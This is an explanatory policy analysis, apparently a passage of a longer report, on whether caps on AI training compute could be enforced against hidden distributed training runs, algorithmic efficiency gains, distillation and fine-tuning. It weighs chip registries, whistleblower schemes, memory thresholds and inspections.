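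Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued in autumn 2024 that compute thresholds probably could not catch a hidden distributed run. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he considers a rule that requires data centres to identify any customer who uses more than a set amount of compute. Anyone who read the rule would know how to avoid it, by dividing a run among enough facilities to stay below the threshold at each one. He also expected distributed training to improve, because almost everyone in AI research would benefit. Large companies want to combine data centres, universities want to pool their few hundred chips, and Chinese developers want to get more from a limited supply.

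Ball did not know whether a distributed run could span data centres owned by different companies, how many sites it could use or whether it could mix different chips. Later work has answered some of these questions in favour of his argument. Covenant-72B combined hardware from many owners, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo can use different types of chip in one run. Ball thought it unlikely that millions of volunteers would train a frontier model on personal computers, and nobody has come close to doing so.

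Lennart Heim, who helped make the general case for governing AI through hardware, and fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that fears about hidden distributed runs were overstated. They said only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even by combining several locations, and a government could track those companies' chip purchases. Anyone else would have to build several data centres, each too big to keep secret, and connect them with conspicuous amounts of new fibre-optic cable. Cloud providers could share their records to catch a customer who split a run among several of them.

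That argument assumed a frontier run. At the time, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Rahman's 34 sites would avoid two of Heim and Pilz's obstacles, because they would need no new cables and would be far too small for satellites to pick out. The only remaining obstacle is buying the chips unnoticed, which is much easier for someone who needs 32 chips than for someone who needs 75,000.

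Ball's argument is therefore stronger against a low cap, while Heim and Pilz's is stronger against a high one. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP is ten times the largest target in Rahman's table, and reaching even that target would cost billions. With a cap that high, the suspects would still be states and a few very rich companies, but any company with a few million dollars could reach the MIRI limit.

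Existing laws give developers little reason to hide a distributed run. Training across sites linked at 100 Mbps costs about three times as much as training in one place, and a company that openly exceeds the European or Californian threshold only has to meet some obligations. Penalties under California's SB 53 reach at most $1 million, so avoiding them would not justify hiding $3.8 billion of hardware. Developers would have an incentive to hide a run only if a government banned it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the costs as "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for someone with a reason to pay them.

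Ansari warns that if distributed training continues to scale, frontier training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Reinforcement learning may speed this up, although Erdil cautioned that researchers did not yet understand it well. Epoch AI notes that the larger decentralised projects become, the less a government can regulate by watching large data centres.

### Illegal but hard to find

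The MIRI draft already forbids Rahman's network. The 34 sites would legally count as one unregistered cluster of 544 chips, and the draft also bars owners from splitting a cluster to avoid registration. MIRI acknowledges that the ban would be hard to enforce, because the owner of a single site could deny that it belonged to anything larger.

Rahman rates six measures for finding or preventing such networks:

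| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
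| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The ratings are Rahman's judgement of how well each measure would work once in place, not results from the simulation. No measure rates higher than medium against a state.

### Why watching the network is not enough

Monitoring internet traffic might not expose a distributed run, even though its sites have to communicate. A site in a 10^25 FLOP run could use less than 40 Mbps, which is below the average American home's upload speed, and most internet traffic is encrypted. Rahman thinks the conditions favour the violator and calls for more research before anyone relies on traffic monitoring.

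Slower connections would make a hidden run much more expensive. At 30 Mbps, the hardware for 10^25 FLOP would cost $119 million instead of $31 million, and at 10 Mbps it would cost $2.8 billion. A government could impose speeds this low only by making the internet much worse for everyone, and it could not check every broadband customer for a faster line. Someone who has spent $800,000 on a site can easily afford a good connection.

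### Registering the chips

A hidden network wastes much of its computing power, so it needs more chips than a data centre to get the same result. A registry of individual chips is therefore more effective against it. If most chips also reported their locations, the authorities would notice when a large number stopped reporting, even before anyone found the chips.

The registry that Rahman rates highly is broader than the one Scher and colleagues propose, which would leave out a site with 16 H100s.

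A registry would have to be nearly complete to enforce a low cap. The world has roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so a registry that missed 0.1% of them would leave 20,000 unaccounted for. That is enough for more than 35 networks of 544 chips, or about a quarter of what the 10^26 run needs. Location checks would help mainly with new chips, which a developer could combine with older, unregistered ones in the same run.

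Rahman expects fixed sets of chips to block the exchange of updates directly. Whether they would depends on how tightly they limit communication between sets, since a limit of one gigabyte per second would still be 80 times the speed of the links in the simulation.

### Whistleblowers

More sites need more buyers, installers and repair workers, and any of them could report the operation. A whistleblower programme also works for chips already in use and requires no new technology.

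Under the draft treaty, employees, contractors, suppliers and researchers could report hidden chips or prohibited training through a confidential channel. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum. Confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them. The treaty would not require rewards, because Scher and colleagues worry that a state might see them as bribes to its citizens to betray it.

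Rahman proposes a more generous scheme to reward people who report unauthorised training runs. It is modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty to people who report financial crimes, and that has recovered billions of dollars. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which had passed the US Senate by the time Rahman wrote, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

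The size of the network largely determines how well this would work. MIRI argued in an April 2026 post that a hidden operation would need tens of thousands of sites, so its owner could never be sure that everyone would stay silent. The largest case in the paper published the following month had 4,706 sites, and the case that breaks MIRI's limit had only two, which a handful of trusted people could install and maintain.

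Rahman rates whistleblower programmes high against private groups but low against states, because a reward offered in Washington may not reach a technician at a military base in another country, and the technician's own government could punish anyone who talked.

### Following the money

Rahman also recommends financial investigation, though the ratings do not include it. Investigators could look for a buyer who splits a large chip order into small ones, much as banks look for split deposits. A private company in a market economy would struggle to hide the $441 million of hardware that, according to the simulation, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need. But an order for 32 H100s looks like many legitimate purchases by universities and ordinary businesses, so investigators would probably need a tip before they examined it.

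### The memory threshold

MIRI added a memory limit to its definition of a covered cluster because of this research. The original definition was based only on arithmetic speed, and this favoured chips with a lot of memory. For example, fifty A100s are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory rather than 1,280 GB. A site with the A100s could train a model of about 240 billion parameters without registering. Under the new rule, owners must also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB, which reduces the largest model an unregistered site can train to about 91 billion parameters.

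The developer must then either train a smaller model on too much text or split a larger one between sites. Rahman estimates that matching the earlier quality would take about five times as many sites and that a 10^25 run would cost roughly 50% more. MIRI's earlier post also gave five times as many sites but said the change "nearly doubles" the cost. On either estimate, the main benefit is more sites to find and more people who might talk.

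The rule would not affect the cheapest way to break the MIRI cap. The two sites in the 10^24 case each have 16 H100s and exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so they stay within both limits. The same is true of the sites in the 10^26 case.

A faster connection would also offset much of the memory limit's effect. At 300 Mbps, the simulation reaches 10^25 FLOP with 23 sites that comply with the limit, for $18.6 million. That is less than the $31 million it would cost at 100 Mbps without the limit, but the model would be worse, with a C_quality of 4.5 × 10^24.

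The proposed threshold for registration is 1,280 GB of memory, although Rahman says at one point that only clusters with 4,000 GB or more would have to register. Rahman expects the rule to affect few legitimate owners, but even small clusters of newer chips would reach the proposed threshold. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory, so an owner could keep only nine of them without registering.

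### Challenge inspections

Inspectors at one site might find software, records or network addresses that lead to the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at once, because a run designed to tolerate failures would continue if the authorities closed them one by one.

Within a country, police could search as many sites as the law allowed. Searches in another country would depend on the treaty. The draft treaty would require a government to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand. Officials could watch the site during that time and search people and vehicles leaving it. That precaution matters more for a small site than for a large data centre, because two servers would fit in a van.

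The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country, or about 40 during a 740-day run. That might be enough to inspect a network of 34 sites if intelligence agencies already knew where to look, but not to find the network by searching at random. Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent. Those treaty inspections covered sites the two governments had declared, so they provide little evidence of how well inspectors would find hidden ones.

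The draft also requires the executive council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on the veto as a sign that something was wrong.

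## Reaching the same capability with less compute

A fixed cap gets weaker even if nobody breaks it. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so the best model a developer can legally train improves each year. This trend is usually called algorithmic progress, although some of it comes from better training data.

### How fast the requirement falls

Ho and colleagues made the most widely cited estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published in 2024. They started from a formula for a language model's loss, the average error in its predictions:

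L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the error that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants. The researchers let N and D count for more each year, as if newer models had more parameters and training tokens than they do, and estimated how fast this increase grew. Across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, which most writers round to three. The estimate excludes improvements in post-training.

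In December 2025 researchers at Epoch AI published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which measured capability by combining scores from many tests and captured some of the gains from post-training. Its main method gave a yearly efficiency gain of 6 times, with confidence intervals from 2 to 50 times depending on the family of models used. Two other methods in the paper gave 10 and 20 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by a researcher who worked on some of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times.

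The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures how much less compute later developers need to match a capability already reached. For several scores on an index of ten tests, it tracks how the smallest training run to have achieved each score shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction in compute was 16× per year, and an average weighted by judgement was about 60×. Results for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which one reader took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The post's overall guess is 20× per year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

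One of its examples compares two Alibaba models on either side of the MIRI cap. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which the cap would have allowed. It outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier and used about ten times as much compute. But Alibaba's technical report says the smaller Qwen3 models were trained partly on the outputs of larger ones, and the cap would have forbidden those larger training runs. The newer model also generates much more text per answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference.

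If the yearly gain is g, a cap permits what once took ten times as much compute after ln 10 / ln g years:

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time until 10^24 FLOP achieves what once took 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 5.7 years |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Epoch AI's December 2025 paper | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | MIRI's median | 10 months |
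| 60 times | MIRI's weighted average | 7 months |

Developers under a low cap would at first be catching up with models that already exist, so the faster rates may apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 20-fold each year, a developer who obeyed the limit could match those models in about 18 months. If it fell threefold each year, matching them would take just over four years. Progress beyond that point would probably be slower, because there would be no stronger model to learn from.

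### Whether a cap would slow the gains

Some of the measured algorithmic progress may depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed modern techniques from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the techniques had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

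Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The second was a better balance between parameters and training text.

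If future improvements follow this pattern, stopping the growth of training runs would also slow efficiency gains. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 52% a year, close to the 50% that Rahman assumes under a treaty. But Gundlach and colleagues used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude. A run of 10^24 FLOP is also large enough to get most of the benefit of the transformer, so the cap would withhold only the benefits of later inventions that need even larger runs.

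*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found that growing compute explains most of the advance at the frontier. Technical improvements had their largest effects on models below the frontier, where a low cap would keep developers.

A cap could also slow research by ruling out large experiments. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Reinforcement learning for reasoning would probably have achieved little with a model as small as GPT-2. Under a cap, researchers could run as many small experiments as their chips allowed, but could not test whether ideas worked above the limit.

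AI capabilities might keep improving under a compute cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that capabilities could stagnate if compute stopped growing, but that a lasting limit might lead researchers to look for methods suited to small runs. Epoch AI's post reports that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and attributes the improvement to better data. No one has seen how a research field behaves under a compute cap, so the 50% figure is a guess. It also assumes that the treaty restricts research.

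### Routes that avoid a large new run

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get a more capable model without a training run that crosses a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, use it to build another, enlarge it, or run it with more compute.

Distillation is a common form of reuse, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several published models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek-R1. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 72.6% of the problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning,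 the model solved 47%.

If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model was trained on each one twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is far below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues used even less compute in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, also from January 2025. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would exempt from registration. The model's score on the AIME 2024 math exam rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, partly because the researchers made it keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped early.

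These results are for mathematics problems with checkable answers and may overstate the gain in other work. According to Epoch AI's post, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability but does not by itself make a higher level possible. Under a cap, it would mainly help people copy the strongest models trained before the cap took effect.

A developer can enlarge a model by copying some of its layers and continuing the training. In 2023, the Korean company Upstage made its 48-layer SOLAR model from two overlapping copies of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. MIRI's draft treaty would treat this as post-training if the original model predated the treaty.

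A model can get better results without further training if it uses more compute at inference, either to write out a longer chain of reasoning or to produce many answers and keep the best. On the index used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 with extended reasoning and 41 without it. Epoch AI's post cites an estimate that early reasoning models reached given scores on science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the training compute otherwise needed.

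The user pays for extra inference on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. Extra inference is therefore an expensive substitute for training if a company has millions of customers, but not if someone wants to do one harmful thing. In one study that the MIRI post cites, language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Aguirre's limits would cover inference. The MIRI draft sets no limit on it, and Scher and colleagues say controlling it would require more invasive measures.

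### Counting compute across related models

A law could count the compute used to train earlier models toward the total for any model built from them, as Aguirre proposes and the European rules do in part. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a compute threshold for fine-tuned models. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have become a separate covered model, while one fine-tuned with fewer would have remained a derivative of the original.

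Strictly adding the compute already spent on a model to that of any further training would work badly with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1's training exceeded that cap, so a student who spent an afternoon adjusting its published weights would break the law. The MIRI draft avoids this with a separate limit for post-training, which ignores the compute spent on the older model. But the draft applies that limit to each run and does not specify whether successive runs on the same model should be added together.

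Hardware records from a power meter or an operation counter can show how much computing a chip did, but not whether the training text came from a larger model. Ansari found that existing rules lack independent checks, and this gap extends to distillation and fine-tuning used to get around a threshold. An inspector would have to trace where the data and the starting weights came from, and a developer could have obtained both from another country as ordinary files.

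### Lowering the cap

The draft treaty allows its technical body to test models trained under the cap and propose lower limits if the models prove too capable. In an emergency, the body's director could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States or China could block that approval and so prevent any lasting reduction.

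A cap meant to prevent a particular level of capability has to fall as that level takes less compute to reach, whereas reporting thresholds tend to rise. Ansari notes that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European reporting threshold to 10^26 FLOP because it is meant to single out the most advanced models, which keep getting larger.

If training efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, which is less than BLOOM used in 2022, and to 3.7 × 10^22 after three. Scher and colleagues add that the size of cluster requiring monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after a year and to a single RTX 4090 gaming card after three and a half years. Reaching that point would take nine and a half years if efficiency grew by 50% a year, and about 17 months if it grew 16-fold a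 year.

Each reduction would bring in more owners with less hardware, whose machines are harder to find. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say it would be morally undesirable to do so. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

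A lower cap would also come too late for models trained legally under the previous one. The technical body would learn that a new method was dangerous by testing a model that used it, and by then the developer might have published the weights.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a treaty must slow algorithmic progress. They worry about sudden jumps as well as the steady trend. They report that Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone with cutting the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of normal progress. They add that a similar invention could arrive with little warning.

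The draft restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute needed to train them. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on training methods designed to work outside monitored facilities. Governments would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or host banned research, but work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

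To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But they estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have basic technical knowledge. They acknowledge that a project to develop a different kind of AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

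Some evidence suggests that secrecy slows the spread of methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for the same capability, and that part of the advantage came from proprietary methods. But companies keep such methods secret because they profit from them, while a researcher under a ban might gain more by publishing.

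Hardware controls would help enforce the ban on the larger experiments. Inspectors would read the code for runs above 10^22 FLOP and allow only techniques on an approved list. They would not review smaller runs. The largest experiments in Gundlach and colleagues' study used around 10^18 FLOP, an amount that 16 unregistered H100s could perform in about a minute.

The restrictions would also have to apply to AI models that do research. Scher and colleagues warn that models able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient methods quickly enough to offset limits on hardware. Authorities would then have to control which inference tasks registered chips run, as well as which models they train.

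How far a government would need to restrict research depends largely on whether important methods can be discovered and tested in small training runs. If the work requires large runs, limits on chips would hold back much of it without a ban on ideas. If small runs are enough, the government would have to control what people study and write, which a hardware rule was supposed to avoid. Scher and colleagues cite the American export controls on cryptography as a precedent for restricting research, but caution that precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it will work. A new training method can fit in a short paper or a few hundred lines of code, and would be as easy to copy as the encryption program PGP.
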